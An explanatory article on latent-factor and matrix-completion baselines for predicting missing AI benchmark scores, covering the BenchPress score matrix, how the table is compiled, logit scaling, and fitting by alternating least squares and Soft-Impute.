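# Latent-factor baselines for predicting AI benchmark scores

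## Benchmark score tables and the idea of a latent factor

A latent-factor baseline is a simple statistical method that uses only a table of existing scores to estimate how an AI model would score on a test that nobody has run on it. It gives each model a few numbers and each test the same number of them, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to predict the score. Researchers use it to avoid running expensive tests and as a point of comparison for more elaborate forecasts of what AI models can do.

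A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix. Most benchmarks yield a score from 0 to 100, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. A table of these scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark is called a score matrix, and most of its cells are empty. In May 2026, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the cells. Merging near-duplicates and dropping rows and columns with few scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Larger collections are even emptier. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Its roughly 200,000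 results would fill about 0.4% of the cells even if each were in a different cell.

### Why cells are empty

Running a benchmark costs money, especially when the model works as an agent and takes many steps with tools on each task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Many of those pairings were new. For example, they found no earlier results on AssistantBench, a set of web errands, for any of the twelve model settings they had chosen. One pass over GAIA, a set of questions that call for web search and reasoning, can cost from $7.80 to $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce twenty research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. Agents' scores also vary between runs, and running each of the nine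 models eight times on each of the nine benchmarks would raise the $40,000 total to roughly $320,000.

Other cells are empty because the benchmarks in use change over time. Developers lose interest in an old benchmark once most models score near its ceiling, and few people run new benchmarks on models that their developers have replaced. Even models released around the same time are not all tested on the same benchmarks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 releases from six leading developers in the year to October 2026 and found that the developers together reported 26 different public benchmarks for coding alone.

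Developers also choose which scores to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes organisations as favouring the benchmarks that show their models at their best. It gives the example of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, that have no GPQA Diamond score. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the result. Selection can also affect the scores that are published. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the Llama 4 row of a score matrix combines results from more than one model.

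It is less clear how much such choices distort the table as a whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares estimates of model ability from benchmarks that leading laboratories report with estimates from benchmarks that they do not, and finds no statistically significant sign of gaming. The test is coarse, since a single report by one laboratory puts a benchmark in the first group. It also addresses only whether published scores overstate the models' ability, not which cells stay blank. The gaps are certainly not random, as well-known models have scores on well-known benchmarks and the rest of the table has few scores.

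Several groups would like the gaps filled. Developers compare many checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, during training. The Pythia project, which produced a family of open models for research on training, released 2,464 checkpoints, and Hugging Face cites a finding that testing at such a volume can cost more than the training. Companies choosing a model want to know how the candidates would do on the benchmark closest to their own work. Academics, journalists and government safety institutes want independent figures that they often cannot afford. For all of these groups, a rough prediction may be enough to decide whether a test is worth running.

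### A worked example

Suppose two models have these scores:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 90 | 75 | ? |

B leads A by 10 points on the first benchmark and by 15 on the second. The average gap is 12.5 points, so a reasonable guess for B's missing score is 40 + 12.5 = 52.5. This guess depends on B's lead being about the same on every benchmark. That is doubtful near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together, so many methods stretch the scale before doing the arithmetic.

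With more than two models, the natural comparison is with the average model. A benchmark's level is its average score, and a model's offset is how many points it tends to score above or below those levels. The prediction for an empty cell is the benchmark's level plus the model's offset.

An offset cannot express a model that is better at code than at mathematics. Take a model C and four benchmarks:

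| | Maths 1 | Code 1 | Maths 2 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark level | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Model C | 50 | 70 | ? | ? |

C scores 10 points below the level in mathematics and 10 points above it in code. Its average offset is therefore zero, so the method predicts 50 for both missing scores, although the row suggests a lower score for Maths 2 and a higher one for Code 2. A different offset would not help, because changing it moves both predictions in the same direction.

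### Factors, loadings and rank

We can fix this by giving each model another number, whose effect varies by benchmark. Suppose this number measures a model's lean towards code, and C's value is 10. It has a weight of +1 on code benchmarks and −1 on mathematics benchmarks. The predictions for C become 50 − 10 = 40 on Maths 2 and 50 + 10 = 60 on Code 2.

The model's number is a latent factor, "latent" because nobody measures it directly: a fitting procedure works it out from the scores. The benchmark's weight is its loading on that factor. With r factors, the general formula is

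predicted score of model m on benchmark b = level of b + (factor 1 of m × loading 1 of b) + … + (factor r of m × loading r of b).

The offset model is a special case of the factor model in which every benchmark has a loading of 1. Letting the loadings vary also captures differences in how widely benchmarks spread the models' scores. In the first example, B's lead over A grew from 10 points to 15, and a single factor with loadings of 1 and 1.5 reproduces both gaps exactly. But the third benchmark then needs its own loading, which can't be estimated from A's score of 40 alone. Estimating it requires other models with scores on that benchmark and on at least one of the first two.

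The number of products in the sum is the rank (strictly, the rank of the table after subtracting the benchmark levels). A table has low rank if a few factors reproduce it well, and it then holds much less independent information than a table of its size could. For 84 models and 133 benchmarks, two factors require 567 numbers (168 for the models, 266 loadings and 133 levels) to describe 11,172 cells. Matrix completion fills the empty cells by assuming that the rank is low.

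Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds a noise term for whatever is specific to each task. The paper applies this factor model to 60 language models and 44 benchmarks, and its results include a real example of model C's problem. Two models had almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A single number per model would have made them look nearly identical, but their factor profiles were clearly different.

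The formula does not show that factors are abilities that exist inside the model, because different sets of factors can give the same predictions. Model C, for example, has a general ability of 0 and a lean towards code of 10. One could instead give it a mathematics factor of −10 and a code factor of +10, with each benchmark loading only on its own subject, and every prediction would stay the same. Maimon and colleagues note that the scores fix the loadings only up to such a rotation, and they treat the names of their factors as labels that researchers add afterwards. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise interpret their two main factors after the fit, one as general capability and the other as a lean towards some domains over others. They say that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, though BenchPress, the predictor they recommend, fits an offset for each model as well as two factors.

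The idea of a latent factor goes back to Spearman (1904), whose *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a common ability, later called *g*. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, allows for several such abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied language models instead of people and found an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tasks, across 29 models and 27 tasks. Psychologists mostly wanted to explain scores they already had. The practice of predicting missing scores comes from recommender systems, which predict how a customer would rate a film. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) starts with an offset for each film and each viewer. If the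 average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe gives 0.3 less than other viewers, then Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 stars. Factors then account for Joe's particular tastes. With models in place of viewers and benchmarks in place of films, this is the formula above.

### Hidden scores and measures of error

Researchers can't check a prediction for a cell with no known score, so they withhold some known scores from the fit, predict them and compare the predictions with the actual values. Somebody chose to measure and publish each of these hidden scores, so accuracy on them may overstate accuracy on the cells that developers left blank.

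Suppose three hidden scores are 50, 80 and 20, and a method predicts 52.5, 79 and 30. The predictions are off by 2.5, 1 and 10 points.

- The median absolute error (MedAE) is the middle value of the misses, here 2.5 points.
- The median absolute percentage error (MedAPE) is the middle value after one divides each miss by the true score. The misses are 5%, 1.25% and 50%, so the MedAPE is 5%.
- R-squared is 1 minus the sum of squared misses divided by the sum of squared distances of the true scores from their own mean. Here it is 1 − 107.25/1800, or about 0.94. A perfect prediction earns 1, and a constant guess at the mean earns 0.
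- Coverage is the share of hidden scores for which the method gives any prediction at all. It is 100% here, and would be 75% if there had been a fourth hidden score that the method left blank.

Each measure can mislead. The median ignores the size of the worst misses. The 10-point error above could have been 40 points without changing the MedAE. Percentage errors can be very large on hard benchmarks, where predicting 4 for a model that scores 2 is a 100% error. R-squared depends on the spread of the scores, so if a researcher pools easy and hard benchmarks, a method that simply predicts each benchmark's average can get a high R-squared without distinguishing between models. A method can also look more accurate by skipping difficult cells, which lowers its coverage. In the main BenchPress test, which hides half of each model's known scores, the method has a MedAE of 4.63 points and a MedAPE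 of about 7.8% at full coverage.

### What a baseline is for

An error of 4.63 points might reflect real insight into what makes models capable, or it might be what anyone would get from the regularities of the table. Comparing it with a baseline, which is a simple predictor, shows which. If a forecast uses the computing power behind each model, the model's family and a theory of the skills each benchmark requires, but its error on hidden scores is as large as that of a baseline with two factors per model, the additions have shown no predictive value. The theory may still be true, but the forecast's accuracy is no evidence for it, because the baseline is just as accurate without it.

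Zeng and Papailiopoulos made a comparison of this kind with GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI. For each hidden score, they showed it five models with similar results and asked for a prediction. When they concealed the names of models and benchmarks, its MedAE was 4.70 points, no better than BenchPress's 4.63 on the same cells. When they showed the names, the error fell to 3.50. GPT-5.5 therefore predicted no better than a small factor model from the numbers alone, and its advantage came from what it knew about the names. It may have understood what the benchmarks require, memorised published scores, or both, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

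A fair comparison must give both predictors the same known scores, test them on the same hidden scores, and use a carefully built baseline. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of the winning entry in a contest to predict film ratings. Koren's team improved its baseline predictors first, and the more complex models that incorporated them improved as a result. Some of an elaborate predictor's accuracy can therefore come from its simplest part, and comparing it with a careless baseline overstates how much the other parts contribute.

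A latent-factor baseline is of little use for a model with no scores, because there are no data from which to estimate the model's factors. Koren and colleagues call this the cold start problem. The method can only predict the average score on each benchmark, so that average becomes the baseline to beat. A forecast based on computing power or model family can still distinguish between two models without scores.

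## Building the table and choosing the scale of the scores

A latent-factor model learns only from the score matrix, so its predictions depend on how researchers compiled that matrix. They have to decide which reports to trust, when two rows or columns represent the same model or benchmark, and whether to transform the scores before fitting.

### From release posts to a matrix

To build the BenchPress matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a queue of prominent recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each model they collected scores from the developer's release post, its technical report, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and its system card, a document about the model's capabilities and risks. Developers usually print rivals' scores next to their own, and the researchers added any new models they found this way to the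 queue. When they found no more, they filled gaps from leaderboards such as MathArena and LiveBench.

Sources often report different scores for the same cell. The matrix takes the score from the release post if there is one, and otherwise from the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page or the leaderboards, in that order, using the newer figure to break ties. For example, OpenAI's release post gives GPT-5.2 100% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, while a model card gives 99%. The matrix uses 100%, and the released data keep 99% as an alternative.

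This order ranks developers' scores above those of independent testers, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' figures may be optimistic. They say that about four in five scores come from model providers' materials, but also that roughly half come from outside the model's own provider. Both figures can be right if many scores come from rival providers' release posts.

The raw collection held 4,493 scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks. The researchers then kept one row per model, usually in the setting that its developer features most prominently, and one column per family of benchmarks. For example, in the released data, Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, the final table has a single LiveCodeBench column and omits the columns for versions 5 and 6. A score from an omitted version can still fill a gap in the main column if both use the same scale. This step left 4,177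 scores for 181 models on 304 benchmarks.

Merging matters because near-duplicates make prediction trivially easy. Suppose the table had two rows for the same model, one at high reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) and one at very high effort. A method could predict a hidden score in one row by copying the other row's score on the same benchmark. Its error would be small, but this would not show that different benchmarks depend on common factors. The near-duplicate row would also make the table's rank seem lower than it should. Duplicate columns cause the same problems.

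Some near-duplicates remain in the final matrix. It has columns for two answer formats of the coding test Aider Polyglot, and it records one set of freelance software tasks both as a percentage solved and as dollars earned. It also has two LongFact benchmarks, which measure how often models make things up. Their scores correlate at 0.997, and a regression from either one predicts the other with a MedAE below 0.4 points. These near-duplicates make BenchPress look slightly more accurate than it would be on unrelated benchmarks.

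Finally, the researchers kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. Removing a benchmark can leave a model with too few scores, and vice versa, so they repeated the filter until nothing changed. This left the table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores. The filter removed more than half of the models and benchmarks but only 38% of the scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not claim that these thresholds are the best. With no minimum, BenchPress has a MedAE of 4.92 points, against 4.63 with the chosen filter. Requiring 15 scores per model and 16 per benchmark leaves a 53 by 53 table and lowers the error to 3.83. Raising the per-model minimum to 20 leaves an empty table. Each error is measured on hidden scores from that filter's own table, so a strict filter looks better partly because it discards the models and benchmarks with the least data.

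### How much a score depends on the test set-up

A model's score on a given benchmark varies from one evaluation to another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite differences of 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and of more than 5 points between harnesses, the programs that pose the questions and mark the answers. Batzner and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

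Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. The model's developer had claimed 65%. The group blames differences in settings, but it often cannot tell which ones, because testers rarely publish their prompts and temperature (how randomly the model chooses words). Under the BenchPress rule, the developer's 65% would take precedence.

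Scores also depend on how answers are marked. GPQA Diamond offers four answers per question, so random guessing earns about 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's tests. The harness gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so this score partly measures whether the model follows formatting instructions. Technical faults can also lower scores. Batzner and colleagues repeated some published tests and found that Pythia models had official scores of zero on one reasoning benchmark because the recorded answers were empty. In the repeat, the models answered and scored low but above zero.

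Subtracting a fixed amount for each harness may not correct for this, because a harness's effect can depend on the model. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps) on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

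Models can be tested at several levels of reasoning effort, so the table also needs a rule for which score to use. BenchPress chooses one level per model, whereas Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes taking the highest score across effort levels and hosting providers. Taking the highest score is meant to capture the upper end of a model's abilities, but it can combine different settings in one row and tends to favour models that testers have tried in more ways. BenchPress rows can also mix settings, because the only available score may come from another setting. The released data mark such scores.

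Stricter rules would remove some of this variation, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that too few scores would remain. They therefore describe BenchPress as predicting the scores that would be publicly reported, not those a controlled test would produce. Its error is 4.63 points, and scores from two harnesses can differ by that much, so some of the error is probably disagreement between reports, which no factor model could remove.

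### Why the filled cells are not a random sample

Standard guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell is equally likely to be known. The known scores are then a fair sample of the whole table, and no row or column is likely to be much emptier than the rest. Benchmark tables violate this assumption because testing concentrates on well-known models and benchmarks. Newer and older models also tend to have scores on different benchmarks.

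Other collections show the same pattern. Batzner and colleagues report that 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems in Every Eval Ever come from five companies. Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it gives priority to the most capable models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Some cells are nearly impossible for outsiders to fill. For example, the raw BenchPress data include Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark that other developers cannot run on their own models.

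Uneven coverage can create misleading correlations. In the BenchPress matrix, GDPval, which rates models on professional work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web search. But only five models, all among the most capable, have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that in such a small group, whichever model is strongest overall tends to lead on both tests, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate. The correlation is poor evidence of how the two scores relate among weaker models.

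The mathematical guarantees therefore do not cover these tables, and researchers have to rely on tests with hidden scores.

### Other public tables

Other available collections include HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project that tests models with its own harness, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran open models on a fixed set of benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used the leaderboard's first version for a complete table of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. It also pooled nine leaderboards by matching model names.

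| Table | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, raw | 188 × 316 | 7.6% | Mostly developers |
| BenchPress, filtered | 84 × 133 | 23.3% | Mostly developers |
| HELM, filtered by the BenchPress rules | 83 × 207 | 57% | Stanford |
| Open LLM Leaderboard 1, MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | Hugging Face |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31.2% | Leaderboard operators |
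| Epoch AI | 264 × 59 | At least 7% | Epoch AI, leaderboards, developers |
| Every Eval Ever, raw | 22,235 × 2,273 | At most 0.4% | Many different testers |
| Every Eval Ever, filtered by the BenchPress rules | 653 × 498 | 7.7% | Many different testers |

The densest tables come from organisations that ran all the tests themselves. Testing every model in the same place also makes the scores more comparable, but it limits the choice of benchmarks. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, has about 4,574 models but only six benchmarks. Such a leaderboard can also include many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so near-duplicate rows are again a problem. Smola accounts for this in one of his tests by withholding whole families of models at once.

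Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks in its table itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' figures for the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. In Every Eval Ever, about 71% of the results come through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and 12% come from Hugging Face.

Adding data can make the table sparser. By August 2026 the raw BenchPress collection had grown to 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The number of scores had nearly doubled since May, but the number of cells had more than tripled, so the share of cells filled fell from 7.6% to 4.3%. After the same filter, it fell from 23.3% to 15.0%.

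### Ceilings, floors and guessing

Equal differences in percentage scores can reflect unequal differences in ability. Once most models score above 95% on a benchmark, a large improvement in ability can add only a few points, as it can when scores are near zero on a very hard benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where benchmarks distinguish better between models.

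The real floor and ceiling may not be 0 and 100. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If some of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model will fall short of 100%. Epoch AI corrects for both with a linear rescaling:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 55% becomes 30/75, or 40%. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% for the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ceiling is then 57%, and a raw score of 28.5% becomes 50%. This assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem. If a model also has a score on the corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the corrected version's score.

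The correction can produce negative scores. Yi-34B-Chat's 15% on GPQA Diamond becomes −13%, so one has to raise it to the bottom of the scale. BenchPress uses the published percentages without correcting them.

### The logit scale

BenchPress converts percentages to logits to deal with the bunching of scores near 0% and 100%. The logit of a proportion p is log(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 94% to 99% adds 1.84 because it removes five-sixths of the remaining mistakes.

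Here is the earlier example of models A and B in logits:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.39 (80%) | 0.41 (60%) | −0.41 (40%) |
| Model B | 2.20 (90%) | 1.10 (75%) | ? |
| B's lead | 0.81 | 0.69 | |

B's average lead is 0.75 logits. Adding it to A's logit of −0.41 on Benchmark 3 gives 0.35, calculated from the unrounded values. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a logit x back to a proportion, which here is 58.6%. The same method gave 52.5% in ordinary percentage points.

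The prediction is higher because B's leads came on easier benchmarks, where each point represents a larger change in the odds. The same lead in logits equals more points near the middle of the scale. B's two leads are also more alike in logits (0.81 and 0.69) than in points (10 and 15), which better fits the assumption of a constant lead, though two benchmarks are far too few to show which scale is better. Using logits also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. If A had scored 95% on Benchmark 3, adding 12.5 points would have given B 107.5%, whereas the logit method would have given 97.6%.

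Probit is a close alternative. It converts a proportion to the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99.9% becomes 3.09. In the example, it predicts 57.0%. Logit has heavier tails than probit, so it stretches the extremes more. The logit of 99.9% is 3.1 times that of 90%, while the ratio for probit is 2.4. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mistakenly describe probit as having the heavier tails.

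They also tried square roots, logarithms and a similar function called arcsinh, which spread out low scores but compress high ones. Another option replaces each score with the model's rank on that benchmark. This removes the bunching but discards how far apart the scores are.

Logits help only modestly. In BenchPress they reduce MedAPE from about 8.3% to 7.8%, and Smola found that they did not help his preferred methods for choosing which benchmarks to run.

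Scores of exactly 0 or 100 have infinite logits, so researchers usually clip them to values slightly inside the scale. Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting its index, and BenchPress also clips before taking logits.

The clipping limit can matter a great deal. On a 30-question test such as AIME 2025, 29 correct answers give a logit of 3.37. A perfect score gives 6.91 with clipping at 99.9%, but 4.60 with clipping at 99%. The last question therefore adds either 3.5 or 1.2 logits, while going from 15 correct answers to 16 adds only 0.13. Small disagreements between sources grow in the same way. GPT-5.2's two reported scores, 99% and 100%, differ by 2.3 logits with clipping at 99.9%.

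### Putting the columns on a common scale

Some benchmarks, such as Codeforces and Chatbot Arena, give ratings instead of percentages, and these can differ by hundreds of points between models. Fitting methods usually minimise squared errors, so a miss of 50 rating points would count 100 times as much as a miss of 5 percentage points. The few rating columns would then dominate the fit.

Standardisation prevents this. It subtracts the mean of each column's known scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, so that every column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. BenchPress first converts the percentage columns to logits, leaving ratings in their original units, and then standardises every column. After making its predictions, it restores each column's spread and mean, then converts logits back to percentages.

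The fit minimises error on the logit scale, but researchers report the median absolute error (MedAE) in points. An error of 0.2 logits is about 5 points for a model near 50%, but only about 1 point for a model near 95%. Within a column, the fit treats these two errors as equal.

Because the empty cells are unevenly spread, standardisation also compares a model with different groups of models on different benchmarks. Suppose a strong model scores 90 on a benchmark that nearly every model has taken, where the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 20. Its standardised score is +2. It then scores 70 on a harder benchmark that only strong models have taken, where the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 5. Its standardised score there is 0. (Both calculations omit the logit step for simplicity.) BenchPress bases a model's offset on the average of its standardised scores, so the offset depends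 partly on which other models took the same tests. The two factors can compensate for this only if enough models have scores on both kinds of benchmark.

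## Fitting a low-rank model to an incomplete table

After standardisation, each known score is a number of standard deviations above or below its benchmark's average. We then look for factors and loadings that reproduce the known scores and also give sensible values for the empty cells. With two factors, the BenchPress table has an average of six known scores for each factor or loading, but some benchmarks have very few scores. Hiding some scores to test the predictions can leave a benchmark with only two, and its two loadings can then reproduce both scores exactly, including their noise. This is overfitting, and it can make the predictions for the empty cells badly wrong. The methods below differ mainly in how they limit it.

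### Offsets plus factors

BenchPress uses a model that Koren and colleagues described for film ratings. Its prediction has four parts:

predicted score = global level + model offset + benchmark offset + residual correction.

The global level is the average of all known standardised scores. The model offset is the model's average minus the global level, and the benchmark offset is the benchmark's average minus the global level. The residual correction is the usual sum of each factor times its loading.

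Standardisation gives every benchmark an average of zero, so the global level and the benchmark offsets are also zero. The prediction is then the model's average standardised score plus the residual correction. At the end, BenchPress restores each benchmark's mean and spread.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compute the offsets as simple averages before fitting the factors. Koren and colleagues estimate offsets and factors together and penalise large values of both. The choice matters most for models with few scores. Suppose a model has one known score, two standard deviations above average. Its BenchPress offset is 2, which leaves no residual for the factors to fit, so BenchPress predicts a score two standard deviations above average on every benchmark. A penalised offset would be smaller, which allows for the one score being lucky or coming from the model's best subject.

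To fit the factors and loadings, BenchPress minimises

sum of (residual − correction)² over the known cells + λ × (sum of squared factors + sum of squared loadings).

A residual here is a known score minus the offsets. Empty cells do not enter the formula. Some earlier recommender systems filled the gaps first and then factorised the complete table, but Koren and colleagues warn that inaccurate guesses can distort the data. The second term is the penalty, and λ (lambda) sets its strength. The penalty grows with the size of the factors and loadings, so the fit makes them larger only where this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

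### Alternating least squares

Because the factors multiply the loadings, no simple formula gives the best values of both at once. If the loadings are fixed, however, finding a model's best factors is a ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Alternating least squares (ALS) takes advantage of this:

1. Start with random loadings.
2. Hold the loadings fixed and calculate each model's factors from its own known scores.
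3. Hold the factors fixed and calculate each benchmark's loadings from the models that have scores on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing.

With a single factor, step 2 has a short formula:

factor = sum of (loading × residual) / (sum of squared loadings + λ).

Both sums run over the benchmarks on which the model has a score. Take a model with three known scores and an offset of 0.5, their average:

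| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised score | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Residual | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Loading | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Benchmark 3 has a loading of 0, so it adds nothing to either sum. The numerator is 0.6 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.75. With λ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.35. The factor is 0.75/1.35, or about 0.556. On a fourth benchmark with a loading of 0.8, the predicted residual is 0.8 × 0.556, or about 0.44.

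Adding the offset of 0.5 puts the model 0.94 standard deviations above average on the fourth benchmark. If that benchmark has a mean logit of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.94 = 1.25, or a score of about 78%. The offset alone would have given 70%.

Without the penalty, the factor would be 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, which reproduces the residuals on Benchmarks 1 and 2 exactly. With λ = 1, it would be 0.33. The penalty has less effect on models with more scores, so predictions for a model with few scores stay closer to its offset. If the model had scores on ten times as many benchmarks, with the same pattern of residuals and loadings, the factor with λ = 0.1 would be 7.5/12.6, or 0.595.

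In step 3, models and benchmarks swap roles. Suppose only one other model has a score on Benchmark 1, and that it has a factor of −0.8 and a residual of −0.7. The new loading for Benchmark 1 is

(0.56 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (0.56² + 0.8² + 0.1) = 0.85,

down from 1. The next round uses this new loading to recalculate the factors.

With two factors, each update solves two equations in two unknowns. A model's factors are (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹Vᵀr, where r lists the model's residuals on the benchmarks it has scores for, V holds those benchmarks' loadings and I is the identity matrix. Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (*Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*, 2014) point out that V differs from model to model because each has scores on different benchmarks. Every row and column therefore needs its own regression, which is slow for millions of film ratings but fast for 84 models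 and 133 benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose λ by withholding some of the training scores and measuring the error on them. The MedAE was 5.39 points for λ = 0.01, 5.20 for 0.1 and 5.62 for 1. These errors are higher than the 4.63 points of the main test, probably because withholding more scores leaves fewer for the fit. The three errors differ little, so the exact strength of the penalty does not seem to matter much within this range.

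### Why BenchPress averages over random starts

Each ALS step finds the best values for one side of the table given the other, so the penalised error never rises. ALS can still settle at a local minimum, where neither step alone can improve the fit but a different combination of factors and loadings would fit better. *Spectral Regularization Algorithms for Learning Large Incomplete Matrices* (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) cites evidence that this can happen when the number of factors is small or the starting point is poor. BenchPress has only two factors, so it runs ALS from ten random starts and averages the completed tables.

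Averaging the factors instead of the predictions would be a mistake. One start might give a model a factor of 0.56 and a benchmark a loading of 0.8, while another gives −0.56 and −0.8. Both predict a residual of about 0.45, but the average factor and the average loading are both zero, and so is their product. Flipping the signs is one of the rotations that leave every prediction unchanged. The penalty does not remove this ambiguity, because a rotation also leaves the sums of squares unchanged. It does fix the overall scale, because doubling all factors and halving all loadings would give the same predictions but generally change the penalty.

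### Soft-Impute

Soft-Impute works on the whole table at once, using the singular value decomposition (SVD), which expresses a complete table as a sum of layers. Each layer is the product of two lists, one with a number for each model and the other with a number for each benchmark. The layer's singular value measures how much it contributes to the table. Keeping the r layers with the largest singular values gives the rank-r table closest to the original in squared error.

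The SVD requires a complete table, so the method as Zeng and Papailiopoulos use it alternates between guessing and approximating:

1. Fill the empty cells with a first guess, such as zero.
2. Compute the SVD and keep the top r layers.
3. Restore the known scores to their cells, and keep the new values in the empty cells.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values in the empty cells stop changing.

Here is a tiny table with one empty cell:

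| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | ? |

If the table has rank 1, one row must be a multiple of the other, so Model B's missing value is 2. From an initial guess of 0, the first four rounds give 0.41, 0.74, 0.99 and 1.18, and later rounds continue towards 2. Stopping early would have an effect similar to a penalty, because it would leave the value closer to zero, which is the benchmark's average in a standardised table.

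The "Soft-Impute" in the BenchPress experiments is what Mazumder and colleagues call Hard-Impute. It keeps a fixed number of layers in step 2, whereas the original Soft-Impute subtracts a constant λ from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. For example, if the singular values are 10, 4 and 1, keeping the top two layers leaves 10, 4 and 0, while subtracting λ = 2 leaves 8, 2 and 0.

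Shrinking the singular values can improve predictions substantially when scores are noisy. Mazumder and colleagues simulated 100-by-100 tables with half the cells missing and as much noise as signal. When the true rank was 10, shrinkage predicted the missing cells well and truncation did poorly. When the true rank was 6, truncation did reasonably well only if it kept about the right number of layers. Hastie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Netflix film ratings, where truncation began to overfit much sooner than shrinkage. Truncation may overfit less on benchmark tables because the analyst keeps only two layers, which limits how much noise the fit can absorb. But it has no penalty to restrain predictions for a model or benchmark with very few scores.

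### Nuclear-norm minimisation

One could also look for the lowest-rank table that agrees with the known scores, but all known exact methods are too slow to use on large tables. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) replaces the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values, with the nuclear norm, which is their sum. Minimising the nuclear norm tends to push small singular values to zero, and the problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

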